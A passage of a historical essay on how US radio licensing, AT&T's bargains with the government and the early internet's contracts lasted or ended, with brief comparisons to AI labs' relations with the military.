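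On 7 and 8 April 1919 Bullard and Hooper met the company's directors in New York and appealed to their patriotism. Bullard told one of them, Owen Young, that President Wilson wanted an American-controlled radio company. Howeth found no record of the instructions Bullard had received, and nobody examined Wilson's part until 1929. By then Wilson and Bullard were both dead. The directors gave up the British sale without a written promise from the government.

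General Electric now had an expensive machine and no customer. By the end of May, naval officers and the company's lawyer had drafted an agreement under which the Navy would urge Congress to give a new company a monopoly of long-distance radio, the two sides would share patents, and a senior officer would attend board meetings. Daniels said he had the authority to sign, but he wanted to consult the cabinet and Congress first because the agreement appeared to create a monopoly. General Electric did not wait for him. It bought British Marconi's shares in American Marconi in September and incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October.

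Daniels's signature might have changed little, because it would have bound the Navy to lobby for a monopoly in a Congress that had just refused it one. Without it, the Navy's influence depended on personal relations and on a few articles in RCA's charter. The articles allowed only American citizens to be directors or officers, barred foreigners from voting more than 20% of the stock, and let the government take part in the company's affairs as far as the directors allowed. Wilson approved Bullard as the government's representative at board meetings. Within 30 months, Young said he knew of no executive department that could speak with authority on radio.

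### The patent pool and its end

No company owned enough patents to build a complete radio system. The worst bottleneck was the three-element vacuum tube, which amplified weak signals. During the war the government had shielded manufacturers from patent suits, but afterwards nobody could legally make the tube without the agreement of rival patent holders. In January 1920 the Navy wrote to General Electric and AT&T, the telephone company, asking them to settle the matter. In July they agreed to share patents and divided the field between telegraph and telephone uses. Westinghouse joined a year later. General Electric made 60% of the equipment RCA sold, and Westinghouse made 40%.

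The Navy soon regretted the result. RCA refused to sell tubes to competing radio operators, or to shipowners who did not use its equipment or its maintenance service. Hooper complained to Young in December 1920 and warned him in January that the company's policies "must inevitably lead to the Department's withdrawal" from their understandings. Young asked for patience. RCA also wanted to use more than 140 government patents but would not license its own in return. The officers had expected RCA to license its patents freely to reputable manufacturers, but that expectation came from the charter Daniels never signed, so they had no contract to enforce.

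Broadcasting disrupted the patent pool more than the Navy could. Warner's *The years to 1938* points out that RCA's founders had not planned for it, and the parties to the patent agreement of July 1920 did not foresee it. Regular broadcasts began in Pittsburgh that November. Americans bought 100,000 receivers in 1922 and 550,000 in 1923. RCA could not meet the demand but sued other manufacturers who tried to. Public resentment led the House to order an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, and in 1927 RCA began to license reputable competitors.

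In May 1930 the Justice Department sued RCA, General Electric, Westinghouse, AT&T and others under the antitrust laws. The main companies settled in November 1932 through a consent decree, a court order the parties accept instead of a trial. General Electric and Westinghouse had to give up their RCA shares and their seats on its board, and the members of the pool could no longer license their patents only to one another. By settling, RCA avoided a guilty verdict that could have led to the loss of its station licenses under a 1927 law against radio monopolies.

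The decree did more to break up RCA's group of owners than to reduce RCA's power. RCA kept its factories, its patents and NBC, the broadcasting network it had founded in 1926. It went on collecting royalties from other manufacturers until a second decree, in 1958, let American rivals use many of its patents free of charge.

### The collapse of 1926 and the Radio Act of 1927

The 1912 Act required the secretary of commerce to issue licenses but gave him no grounds for refusing one, which mattered little until hundreds of stations wanted to broadcast. A federal court confirmed in 1923 that he had no grounds for refusal. Herbert Hoover, then the secretary, still kept order by assigning wavelengths, delaying new applications and letting owners sell a station along with its license. Frequencies became, in effect, valuable property. In September 1926 AT&T sold the New York station WEAF to RCA for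 $1 million, of which $800,000 was for the frequency.

In April 1926 another federal court held that Hoover could not even choose a station's wavelength or hours, and in July the acting attorney general agreed. By December some 75 new stations had gone on the air, and about as many had moved to new wavelengths. Listeners heard squeals and whistles from the interfering signals. *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum* (Hazlett, 1990) shows that state courts were already working out a remedy. When a newcomer moved close to the frequency of the Chicago station WGN, an Illinois judge ruled that WGN had acquired a right to its frequency by using it first.

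Congress rejected that solution in the *United States Radio Act of 1927*. The law set up a Federal Radio Commission, which could grant a license only if it served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". A broadcasting license lasted three years at most, and every applicant had to sign away any claim to a frequency based on past use.

Some legislators deliberately guarded against lock-in. Senator Robert Howell had proposed such a waiver in 1926 "to force to the surface now, and not 25 years from now" any claim to own part of the spectrum. The waiver worked legally, since no broadcaster ever acquired title to a frequency. But the commission could renew licenses repeatedly, and stations kept the same frequencies for decades. Short license terms don't prevent a lasting arrangement if the holder can expect renewal.

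Limits on foreign control also appeared in a private company's charter before they became law. The 1927 Act barred licenses to any company with a foreign officer or director, or with more than one-fifth of its stock voted by foreigners. RCA had written almost exactly the same limits into its charter in 1919, and a 1917 bill for naval control, which failed in Congress, had contained similar ones. The charter may not have caused the statute, since the same fear of foreign control lay behind all three texts. The one-fifth limit on license holders is still in force.

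### What lasted and why

The Communications Act of 1934 replaced the radio commission with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and carried over the 1927 rules. By then, most arrangements from the previous 30 years had become fixed or disappeared.

| Arrangement | What it rested on | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing of private stations | Statutes of 1912, 1927 and 1934 | Still in force |
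| Separate government frequencies | The same statutes | Still in force |
| Commercial broadcasting | Station licenses and private investment | Still dominant |
| Naval operation of nearly all stations | Wartime powers and purchases | Ended in 1920 |
| RCA's exclusive patent pool | Private contracts | Broken up in 1932 |

Licensing lasted because broadcasters benefited from it. It kept stations from drowning each other out, and it also helped existing broadcasters when it kept out newcomers. The government's method of choosing among applicants was less durable. Hazlett notes in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum* that officials compared rival applicants at hearings from 1927 to 1981. Congress later allowed lotteries and then auctions under the same licensing power.

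Government frequencies had a different kind of protection. The 1912 Act exempted federal stations from licensing. In June 1922 Hoover brought seven agencies together in what became the Interdepartment Radio Advisory Committee, which still coordinates federal use. The 1927 Act then gave the president the power to assign frequencies to government stations, and section 305 of *Title 47* of the U.S. Code keeps that rule in almost the same words. Companies answer to the FCC and federal agencies to the president, so neither regulator can simply take the other's frequencies. *Celebrating America 250* (2026), published by NTIA, which now manages federal frequencies, says this two-regulator system "still prevails".

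Congress has kept federal and non-federal spectrum separate for more than a century, but it has repeatedly changed how much is on each side. Since the early 1990s, federal users have given up or agreed to share several gigahertz. A 2025 law orders the government to make 800 megahertz available for commercial wireless use, 500 of it from federal holdings.

No one with enough power wanted to keep the arrangements that ended. The Navy needed a new law to keep operating radio stations after the war, and shipping, radio and amateur interests all had reasons to oppose one. The patent pool depended on contracts that bound only those who signed them, so set makers, Congress and the Justice Department were free to attack it. The pool was also formed before broadcasting, and broadcasting turned a private dispute over ships' radios into a grievance shared by millions of listeners.

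What the Navy won in statutes outlasted what it obtained through its close relationship with RCA, which gives some support to the view that contract terms are weak. But the statutes lasted partly because they gave the armed forces something every government wants. Separating the effect of the early choice from the effect of that interest requires a comparison with a country that chose differently.

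### Britain's different choice

Britain began in much the same way. Its Wireless Telegraphy Act of 1904 required station operators to have a license from the postmaster general, who ran the Post Office. The armed forces had a lot of influence there too. In 1920 the Post Office stopped the Marconi company's experimental broadcasts from Chelmsford after complaints that they interfered with military and aviation signals.

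Britain and the United States diverged over broadcasting. In 1922 several British manufacturers wanted to broadcast. The Post Office knew about the crowded American airwaves and was unwilling to choose among the manufacturers or license them all, so it pressed them to form a single British Broadcasting Company. Listeners paid for it through an annual license fee and, at first, a royalty on each receiver. A government committee then recommended replacing the company with a public body. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) took over under a royal charter on 1 January 1927, less than eight weeks before President Coolidge signed the Radio Act. The BBC had no domestic commercial competitor in television until 1955, or in licensed radio until 1973.

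Radio technology therefore did not require commercial broadcasting. The comparison with Britain is weaker evidence that Americans could have chosen a BBC in 1922. Britain already had a Post Office that ran the telegraphs and nearly all the telephones, and it could tell manufacturers what kind of company it would license. Hoover could not lawfully refuse a license applicant, and the American government had just given back the stations it controlled. The choices made in the 1920s mattered in both countries, but earlier institutions had already limited the options.

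Both countries reserved frequencies for their armed forces and kept the power to take over stations in an emergency. This suggests that the US government would have received a share of the spectrum even if Congress had written the 1912 Act differently. How broadcasters were paid and whom they served depended much more on decisions that could have gone another way.

### Four dates for the decisive moment

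Historians disagree about when American radio took its lasting form. *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas 1987) traces the rise of military and corporate control to the years from 1912 to 1919 and ends in 1922, before most Americans owned a receiver. The economic historian Hugh Aitken gave great weight to 1919, when the Navy and General Electric created RCA. Both are persuasive about who held the patents and the transmitters, but in 1922 nobody had settled who would get the scarce frequencies or how stations would be funded.

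Hazlett puts the turning point in 1926 and 1927. He argues that legislators understood that private property rights could prevent interference, since a market in frequencies existed and the Illinois court had just recognized a right to a frequency. In his view, they chose licensing as a bargain that protected existing broadcasters from new competitors and gave politicians influence over a powerful medium. He was answering the economist Ronald Coase, who had argued in 1959 that Congress adopted licensing by mistake because it did not see that property rights could work.

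Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, accept that Congress knew what it was rejecting but dispute Hazlett's account of its motive. They quote many legislators who feared that a few owners would buy up the stations and control political debate. The ban on foreign control also fits this reading better than Hazlett's, because broadcasters gain nothing from a law that reduces the number of people who can buy their stations. Public speeches can't prove what politicians privately wanted, but on either account Congress knowingly rejected a workable alternative.

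A fourth date comes from McChesney's *Telecommunications, Mass Media, and Democracy*, which covers 1928 to 1935. In 1928 the new commission reassigned frequencies and gave most of the best ones to commercial stations, many of them tied to networks. Educators, labor unions and religious groups then campaigned for a system in which nonprofit broadcasters would have the leading role. Campbell's review of the book, *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, quotes its claim that the present system was "the product of an intense and multifaceted" political conflict. If McChesney is right, the 1927 Act did not settle the matter, because the same law could have supported a different allocation.

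These dates differ partly because they concern different institutions. Congress created the government's separate legal position in 1912, the Navy helped put long-distance radio in American hands in 1919, and public ownership of the frequencies dates from 1927. The actual disagreement is between Hazlett and McChesney, over whether commercial broadcasting was still open to challenge after 1927.

In a sequel to his 1990 article, Hazlett (2014) argues that Congress had watched the commission at work for seven years before re-enacting its law in whole in 1934, and that this is good evidence it had got the policy it wanted. But we would expect the same vote if broadcasters had become too strong to dislodge. In May 1934 Senators Robert Wagner and Henry Hatfield proposed to reserve a quarter of broadcasting capacity for nonprofit stations, and the Senate voted them down by 42 to 23. The proposal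 gave reformers an alternative to vote for, but many nonprofit stations had already closed or sold out, and the networks had seven years of investment to defend.

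## The telephone and AT&T's bargains with the government, 1913 to 1984

AT&T, the telephone company that joined the radio patent pool in 1920, struck several bargains with the federal government between 1913 and 1982. They are a better test than radio of whether a deal between one company and the government can survive courts, elections and new laws. They also test whether the military's dependence on a company protects such a deal, because the Defense Department defended AT&T against the Justice Department for about thirty years.

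AT&T headed the Bell System, which combined local telephone companies across the country with a long-distance network and a manufacturer, Western Electric. Thousands of independent companies entered the business after Bell's patents expired in 1894. Their exchanges did not connect with Bell's, so in a town with both, customers of one company could not call customers of the other, and many businesses paid for two telephones. Theodore Vail, AT&T's president, wanted a single national system, which he advertised from 1907 as "universal service", and he bought independents to build it.

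### The promises of 1913

By the end of 1913, according to Mueller's *Universal Service* (1997), AT&T faced lawsuits over rates or competition in almost every state and a federal antitrust suit in the Pacific Northwest. Postmaster General Albert Burleson was helping two congressmen draft a bill to nationalize long-distance lines. When AT&T tried to take over a group of independent telephone companies in Ohio, it learned that the authorities would treat the merger as illegal.

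On 19 December Nathan Kingsbury, an AT&T vice president, sent the attorney general a letter with three promises, which became known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, the largest telegraph company. The stake was roughly 30%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. AT&T would also stop buying independents that competed with it and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. Mueller describes a general ban on purchases, while Broadband Breakfast says the ban applied only when the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal regulator, objected.

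The same day, Wilson (1913), in *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds*, told the attorney general it was "very gratifying that the company should thus volunteer" to accept competition. The independents' trade journal called AT&T's letter a "gift from Santa Claus Bell".

The offer of long-distance connections was worth little. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, while 95% of calls went shorter distances. An independent had to build its own line to the nearest Bell exchange and pay the usual charge plus a ten-cent surcharge per call, two or three times what state regulators normally set. Its customers could then call Bell's customers but could not receive calls from them. Mueller found no evidence that any sizable independent accepted these terms. The number of independent telephones connected to Bell grew by 8% from 1912 to 1913, before the offer, but by only 3% from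 1915 to 1916. Burt Hubbell, who ran the independent company in Buffalo, New York, asked for two-way connections in 1914. Kingsbury refused, and Hubbell's complaint to the Justice Department achieved nothing.

In return, AT&T escaped federal prosecution for the time being and quieted some of the demands for public ownership. It kept its local companies, its long-distance network and Western Electric. It did sell Western Union, and the government did not have to enforce that promise once the sale was complete.

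### Why the ban on purchases gave way

The ban on purchases had more effect at first. It halted hundreds of negotiations and left Bell facing a rival exchange in 1,234 communities. But within three years the Justice Department was letting AT&T and the independents trade territories. In western New York, Bell took over Buffalo and Hubbell's side took Rochester and Jamestown. The department did not object to these trades, though they ended competition in each town, as long as they had wide local support and did not increase Bell's share of the nation's telephones.

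Mueller's figures for cities of more than 5,000 people show that the ban worked only briefly. The number of these cities with competing exchanges fell by 66 in 1911, by only 16 in both 1914 and 1915, and then by 82 in 1916.

Many accounts give the Kingsbury Commitment a much larger role. CircleID (2013) treats it as part of Vail's plan for a government-approved monopoly. *100th anniversary of the kingsbury commitment* describes it as one of the first federal actions to promote connections between competing networks. Mueller rejects both views, arguing that it had no effect on long-distance connections and was only "a brief pause on the road to regulated monopoly".

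In Mueller's account, monopoly came mainly because telephone users wanted to reach everyone through one company. Hubbell's Buffalo exchange, with about a third as many subscribers as Bell's, kept losing ground even though it advertised its lower rates and installed automatic switches. In Jamestown, where Hubbell had more subscribers than Bell, his share was growing. This is the coordination effect that Arthur described. In a student's 1916 survey in Los Angeles, all 50 businessmen and 48 of 50 professional men said they were troubled by being unable to reach people on the other system, compared with 66% of the housewives. The survey was small, and nobody knows how the student chose the respondents, but it fits Mueller's finding that businesses led the campaigns for a single system.

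Mueller's evidence also shows that AT&T influenced what the public came to want. In 1915 Los Angeles voted by 63,194 to 14,921 to make the two local companies connect their networks, which would have kept both in business. The city's engineer had already reported that connecting them would cost about $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, roughly a third of the companies' combined revenue. The city then used the expiry of Bell's franchise to force a merger. In Kentucky, the head of Bell's local company expected to wait "until the people there get tired of two systems". AT&T refused to connect with rivals in large cities partly because connection would have removed the pressure to merge, and it wanted the higher rates a merger would bring.

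As Mueller points out, federal and state officials had the legal power to stop the mergers, so monopoly was not inevitable. But he argues persuasively that the 1913 letter did little to cause the monopoly. By García-Montoya and Mahoney's test of importance, the telephone industry would probably have ended up much the same without the letter.

### A year under the Post Office

The First World War gave Burleson control of the telephones after all. Congress approved a joint resolution on 16 July 1918, which Burleson (1918) cited as his authority in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*. The Post Office took over the system at the end of that month. Janson and Yoo (2013), in *The Wires Go to War*, ask why the government gave the system back when nearly every other country kept its telephones in public hands.

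Government operation ended partly because it was expensive for customers. About a month after the takeover, according to Purple Motes' *government takeover of all telephone systems* (2010), Burleson introduced a charge for connecting a telephone anywhere in the country. In January 1919 he raised long-distance rates by about 20%, and in March he approved broad changes to Bell's local rates. Prices generally were rising by 17% a year, and state regulators would probably have granted increases more slowly. The public turned against government operation, as Broadband Breakfast's *While Most Countries Put Telephones Inside the Post Office* recounts, and the owners got their companies back on 1 August 1919, more than eight months after the fighting ended. Janson and Yoo conclude that the episode shows "the inherent limits of relying on war to justify extraordinary actions". That conclusion also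 fits the Navy's loss of its radio stations seven months after the telephone companies were returned.

The year helped AT&T in two ways. The company got higher rates without having to win them from each state, and public ownership, the threat that had pushed it to bargain in 1913, lost much of its appeal. John and Laborie attribute some of this loss of appeal to the Army Signal Corps's wartime telephone project, because it improved the reputation of private management.

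The war also weakened the ban on purchases. Unions asked the secretary of war to merge the companies and free technicians for the Signal Corps, and city governments asked Burleson to approve local mergers. About 1,000 places still had competing exchanges after the war. AT&T and the independents both wanted to merge, but the 1913 promise and the Clayton Act, an antitrust law, stood in their way. In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which let competing telephone companies merge if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved. Senator Graham argued that most people preferred one system, even at a higher rate, to having two telephones.

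The Kingsbury Commitment lasted about seven and a half years, and the Justice Department waived its main provision for the last five. The monopoly that followed lasted much longer, because many people had reasons to protect it. State regulators had already begun to keep competitors out. In 1912 Ohio's utility commission refused to let a new company serve the village of New Washington, even though the village government supported the application and the company offered lower rates. By the mid-1920s local competition had disappeared. The Communications Act of 1934 moved federal oversight to the FCC but left the monopoly in place.

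### The Defense Department's defense of AT&T

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted AT&T to license its patents to anyone who applied and to sell Western Electric, which would be split into three companies. Holmes Baldridge, a Justice Department official, later told Congress that the complaint had been largely his personal project, according to History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* (the title should say Western Electric).

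When settlement talks began in 1953, AT&T was already a major military supplier. It built missiles and managed Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and it was about to receive a large contract for SAGE, a computer network for air defense. A later Western Electric handbook for new managers listed defense and space work as one of the company's two major goals.

Greene, the federal judge who later oversaw the company's break-up, gives the fullest account of what happened next in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* (1983). He relied largely on a 1959 report by a House antitrust subcommittee. In February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett for help. The next month Lovett wrote to the attorney general, asking him to postpone the case because of the Korean War, but the attorney general refused. The subcommittee later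 found that nobody at the Defense Department had investigated whether a trial would interfere with military work.

AT&T had more success after Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953. His antitrust chief had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. In June the new attorney general, Herbert Brownell, met AT&T's general counsel at a judicial conference. By the counsel's account, Brownell wanted to "get rid of the case" and suggested that the company could easily find practices to give up without really harming its business.

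That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why the department should want the case to end. AT&T wrote a memorandum and made it look like the department's own work. A week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed an almost identical letter to Brownell, saying that separating Western Electric from AT&T would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

The Justice Department also consulted the FCC, which said it did not consider the sale of Western Electric essential. AT&T had lobbied every commissioner individually. The commissioners left out a paragraph, drafted by the staff lawyer Bernard Strassburg, admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would make them.

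A court in New Jersey approved the settlement on 24 January 1956, after a hearing whose transcript runs to six pages. AT&T kept Western Electric but agreed to stay out of every business except regulated communications. Western Electric could make equipment only for the Bell System and the government, and AT&T had to license its patents to all applicants.

The Defense Department's support clearly helped AT&T, but it was not enough by itself. The department made much the same argument in 1952 and 1953, and only the attorney general in office in 1953 was receptive. The election between the two requests mattered at least as much as the military's dependence on AT&T. AT&T also accepted limits on its business and patents, which the Defense Department had no reason to resist because they did not affect military work.

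### What the 1956 decree did to innovation

The decree required AT&T to license its existing patents free of charge and let it charge a reasonable royalty for later ones. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) measures the effect by comparing Bell's patents with closely matched patents that belonged to other owners, whose licensing terms the decree did not change. If later inventors began citing Bell's patents more often than the matched ones, the decree was the likely reason.

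*How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, the economists' own summary on VoxEU, reports that other companies' patents cited Bell's about 17% more in the decree's first five years than they otherwise would have. That is around 1,000 extra citations, which implies roughly 6,000 without the decree. The economists make a back-of-the-envelope estimate that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two thirds of the increase.

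The gains came only outside telecommunications. Watzinger and colleagues conclude that free patents do little in a market where the dominant company keeps its structure. Bell's local companies went on buying from Western Electric, so a rival with free access to Bell's designs still had few customers for its telephone equipment. AT&T and the Defense Department had fought for AT&T to keep Western Electric, and that part of the deal limited what the rest could achieve.

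Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and Bell's patents may have differed from the matched ones in ways the comparison missed. History of Computer Communications also doubts that the decree changed AT&T's behavior much, since the company already licensed its patents liberally and had shared its knowledge of the transistor. Still, the finding that small newcomers gained most is hard to explain if AT&T's earlier licensing had already given everyone easy access.

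### The suit of 1974 and the break-up

On 20 November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, because it thought the 1956 decree had failed to protect competition. Some of its career staff had resented that settlement for years and wanted to win in court what political appointees had given away, according to History of Computer Communications. Greene ruled that the old decree did not prevent a new suit.

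The new suit also continued through two changes of party in the White House. The trial opened in January 1981 and paused for six weeks, partly so that Ronald Reagan's new administration could consider a settlement. The talks failed, and the trial resumed under Reagan's antitrust chief, William Baxter.

The Defense Department again took AT&T's side. It argued in a study that the military needed the Bell System to remain a regulated national monopoly, and that separating local from long-distance service would cause substantial harm. AT&T wanted to use the study as evidence. After a hearing on the study's origins, Greene (1981), in *United States v. American Tel. and Tel. Co*, found that AT&T had not written it but had supplied nearly all of its technical content. AT&T was the only private company that the department allowed to comment on the draft. The officials responsible for the study lacked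 the skills to check the data, and their superiors made no serious effort to do so.

Greene admitted the study because the department had held the same opinion for decades and would probably have expressed it without AT&T's help. But he gave it less weight than he would have given an independent study, and he criticized the officials for "direct cooperation with a defendant" in the government's own lawsuit. An almost identical arrangement in 1953 had stayed secret until the House subcommittee investigated. This one came out in court in 1981, while the case was still open, and damaged the department's argument.

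AT&T and the Justice Department settled on 8 January 1982. AT&T agreed to give up its 22 local companies but keep its long-distance network, Western Electric and Bell Laboratories. The local companies would have to treat all long-distance carriers equally. In return, the government agreed to end the 1956 limits on AT&T's business.

Those limits had already begun to weaken. Computers had made it hard to distinguish communications from data processing. In 1980 the FCC decided that AT&T could sell data services through a separate subsidiary. The following year the New Jersey court agreed with AT&T, over the Justice Department's objection, that the decree did not forbid this. In Mahoney and Thelen's terms, this was conversion, because the decree's wording stayed the same but the court interpreted it in a new way.

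The two sides tried to present the settlement as a modification of the 1956 decree, and the New Jersey judge approved it within three days. But Greene insisted on a full public review under the Tunney Act, which requires judges to decide whether antitrust settlements are in the public interest. More than 600 people and organizations sent comments. Greene demanded continued court supervision partly because AT&T, the Justice Department and the Defense Department had cooperated since the 1950s "in a manner that does not instill confidence". The secrecy that had helped AT&T in 1956 therefore contributed to limits on its freedom.

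The Defense Department still opposed the break-up, but Greene cited trial testimony that the military increasingly relied on its own networks and other suppliers. The department received only a promise that the separate local companies would maintain a single point of contact for national emergencies. Greene approved the settlement in August 1982 after the parties accepted his changes, and the Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in February 1983.

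The break-up took effect on 1 January 1984. AT&T's local companies, now combined into seven regional ones, had assets worth about $115 billion, three quarters of the Bell System's total, according to American Heritage's *breaking connection*.

### Lifespans and the effect of military dependence

| Arrangement | Lifespan | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Kingsbury Commitment | 1913 to 1921, with waivers in the last five years | A law that AT&T and the independents both wanted |
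| Post Office operation | 1918 to 1919 | The return of peace and anger at higher rates |
| Consent decree of 1956 | 26 years | A new antitrust suit and a settlement that suited AT&T better |
| Settlement of 1982 | 14 years | The Telecommunications Act of 1996 |

The courts approved or supervised these arrangements but did not strike any of them down. The election of 1952 helped AT&T escape the first suit, but the elections of 1976 and 1980 did not end the second. Congress replaced both the Kingsbury Commitment and the 1982 settlement with legislation. AT&T's nationwide monopoly over local service, which no single bargain had created, lasted about six decades because regulators, AT&T and most of the independents preferred it to competition.

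Military dependence probably helped to keep Western Electric within AT&T after 1956, and AT&T still owned it after the break-up. That dependence did not keep the rest of the Bell System together once the military had other suppliers and the Justice Department was determined to win. An AI lab that expects to be indispensable could lose its protection in the same way. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in about half a year, whereas in the 1950s it had no obvious replacement for AT&T.

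The telephone is weaker evidence about limits on military use, because none of AT&T's bargains contained such limits. The Defense Department was defending a supplier that gave it what it wanted. If a company's terms had limited how the armed forces used their telephones, the department's dependence on the company might have made it fight those terms instead.

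## The internet and its government contracts, 1969 to 2016

In the early 1970s AT&T reportedly declined a chance to take over the network that grew into the internet, and the Defense Department, which had paid for the network, kept running it. A series of government agreements, most with an end date, later determined who controlled the internet's central functions. Their history shows whether arrangements that officials call temporary do end, and what remains when a military technology becomes civilian.

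### The search for someone to run ARPANET

The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened ARPANET in 1969 so that researchers at different sites could use one another's computers. The first four sites were the University of California's campuses in Los Angeles and Santa Barbara, the University of Utah, and the Stanford Research Institute (SRI). By June 1974, 20 of the network's 46 nodes belonged to government agencies, mainly military ones, according to History of Computer Communications' *Networking*. ARPANET cost about $10 million over four years, a small share of the $833 million ARPA spent in that time.

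In 1971 Larry Roberts, who ran the project, realized that a research agency had no legal authority to operate a communications network. He wanted a private company to take it over and still give the military priority. AT&T turned him down, and Bolt, Beranek and Newman (BBN), the contractor that had built the network, showed little interest.

AT&T's refusal has become a standard example of corporate blindness. Bob Taylor, who had recruited Roberts, said that working with AT&T "would be like working with Cro-Magnon man" (*The Backbone*, 2018). But it is unclear exactly what AT&T refused. Roberts wrote in 1978 that ARPA had asked whether AT&T would take over "part of the ARPANET" and offer a public service. *What if?* (eagle!wdr, 1981), a Usenet post, quoted the passage with mock praise for the company's foresight. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's protocols, told a mailing list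 of internet historians only that, as far as he knew, AT&T "were invited to participate in it and declined" (*New journal article on IMPs, modems and gateways*, 2019).

In the same exchange Alex McKenzie, a former BBN engineer, quoted an interview in which Roberts said that AT&T's Washington division liked the revenue from leasing lines to ARPANET, but Bell Labs decided the idea was "not compatible with the plan", and the company never formally replied. Roberts approached AT&T himself, so his account deserves more weight than Cerf's. The 1956 decree probably wasn't the obstacle, because the Federal Communications Commission soon approved similar services as regulated communications, which the decree allowed.

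Roberts also commissioned a study of the alternatives from a firm set up by Paul Baran, one of the inventors of packet switching, the technique ARPANET used. Baran and Cerf feared that a few companies would dominate the new market. In January 1974 they recommended a consortium that would settle payments between networks, enforce common standards and keep the market open to newcomers. The Defense Department weighed the options for another year, and on 1 July 1975 it gave the network to its own Defense Communications Agency.

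Military operation was therefore a fallback. The department had considered handing the network to a private company or a consortium, and both are plausible counterfactuals in Capoccia and Kelemen's sense. Companies meanwhile commercialized the technology without the network. Three BBN employees left to start a packet-switching company in 1972. Their company failed, but BBN formed its own, Telenet, and hired Roberts to run it. *Inter-Networking* (2019) explains that such networks made long-distance access affordable for smaller computer services. General Telephone bought Telenet in 1979 for about $58 million.

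### The switch to TCP/IP and the military split

ARPANET's computers originally communicated using a set of technical rules, or protocol, called NCP, which worked within a single network. In the 1970s DARPA funded the development of TCP/IP, new protocols that let separate networks exchange traffic.

Jon Postel, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who edited the network's technical documents, wrote the plan for the change in November 1981. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* set the goal of "a complete switch over" from the old protocol, NCP, to the new one, TCP, by 1 January 1983. Each organization had to convert its own machines, starting by 1 January 1982. In the meantime, relay computers would pass traffic between machines that used only NCP and machines that used only TCP. On 1 January 1983 the Defense Department, which ran the network, stopped supporting NCP, and sites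 that had not converted lost their connections.

The Defense Department could do this partly because the network was still tiny. David Clark of MIT wrote in 1982 that the internet contained no more than 25 active networks and a few hundred host computers (quoted in Malcic 2016, *The problem of future users*). Making such a change now would be far harder. Engineers published a successor to the internet's addressing protocol in the 1990s, but much of the world's traffic still uses the old version because nobody can order everyone to switch on the same day. Arthur's urn model predicts that such changes become harder as a network grows.

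In October 1983 the Defense Department divided ARPANET in two. Military sites moved to a new network, MILNET, for operational traffic, and research sites stayed on ARPANET. Because both networks used TCP/IP, they could still exchange mail through controlled connections. As in the 1912 division of radio frequencies, the armed forces got a space under their own rules, but the Defense Department also kept running ARPANET. By 1990 the government had shut ARPANET down.

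The Defense Department kept a role in the internet. In 2002 two of its agencies still operated two of the 13 root servers, the computers at the top of the naming system. The .mil domain, one of the first created, also survives. But direct military management ended for civilian users when ARPANET closed, about twenty years after its first connection.

### The ban on commercial traffic

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, became a new sponsor of the civilian part of the internet. From 1987, IBM, the telephone company MCI and Merit, a consortium of Michigan universities, built NSFNET under an NSF award. This high-speed network connected other networks that together served more than 4,000 research and educational institutions. Because the NSF was paying for research and education, its acceptable use policy kept most commercial traffic off the network.

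The NSF's policy against commercial use of NSFNET is the closest thing in the internet's history to an AI lab's usage policy, although here the government was limiting private users. It did not last long. In 1992 Congress gave the NSF authority to allow commercial activity on the network, which made it easier to connect with new commercial networks, according to NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). In April 1995 the NSF retired NSFNET, and commercial carriers took over the traffic. Congress had already shown that it did not want to keep the ban, and because the ban depended on the NSF's control of the main network, it lost its force once other companies could carry the same traffic.

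TCP/IP survived both changes of sponsor partly because it faced no dominant commercial rival. In the 1970s and 1980s, computer manufacturers and telecommunications carriers competed to sell their own network products, but no single company or technology dominated the market, according to Abbate's *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet*. Her book *Inventing the Internet* describes the history as one of "collaboration and conflict" among many kinds of participant (quoted in Whiki's *Abbate 1999*). On that view, the Defense Department's early support mattered a great deal, but it could not have made the protocols universal without universities, foreign researchers and companies that had their own reasons to adopt them.

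### Postel's list and the contract with Network Solutions

Every computer on the internet needs a unique numerical address, and every name, such as senate.gov, has to lead to one place, so somebody must keep a list. In June 1973 Elizabeth "Jake" Feinler, who ran ARPANET's information center at SRI, was keeping a directory by hand on stapled sheets of printer paper. Postel, then a graduate student in Los Angeles, maintained the official list of names and addresses. He continued this work under DARPA contracts after he moved to the University of Southern California. People came to call it the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), but IANA was never an organization. In 1998 the Commerce Department wrote that the title "describes a function more than an entity".

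In 1983 and 1984 Postel and his colleagues replaced the central list with the domain name system. It arranges names in a hierarchy, with categories such as .com, .edu and .mil near the top. The root, at the top of the hierarchy, is a file that lists every top-level domain, and the root servers copy and consult it. Mueller's *Ruling the Root* describes the root as the only point of centralized control in an otherwise distributed and voluntary network.

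Malcic's archival research shows that the designers changed their administrative rules much more easily than their system of names, whose main categories are still in use. They first made a "Responsible Person" at each organization answer for its users. The role often went to vice presidents or senior scientists, who forgot their own passwords and could not reactivate anyone else's. Feinler called the scheme "an administrative nightmare", and by the end of 1986 the designers had given the job to people who ran the computers.

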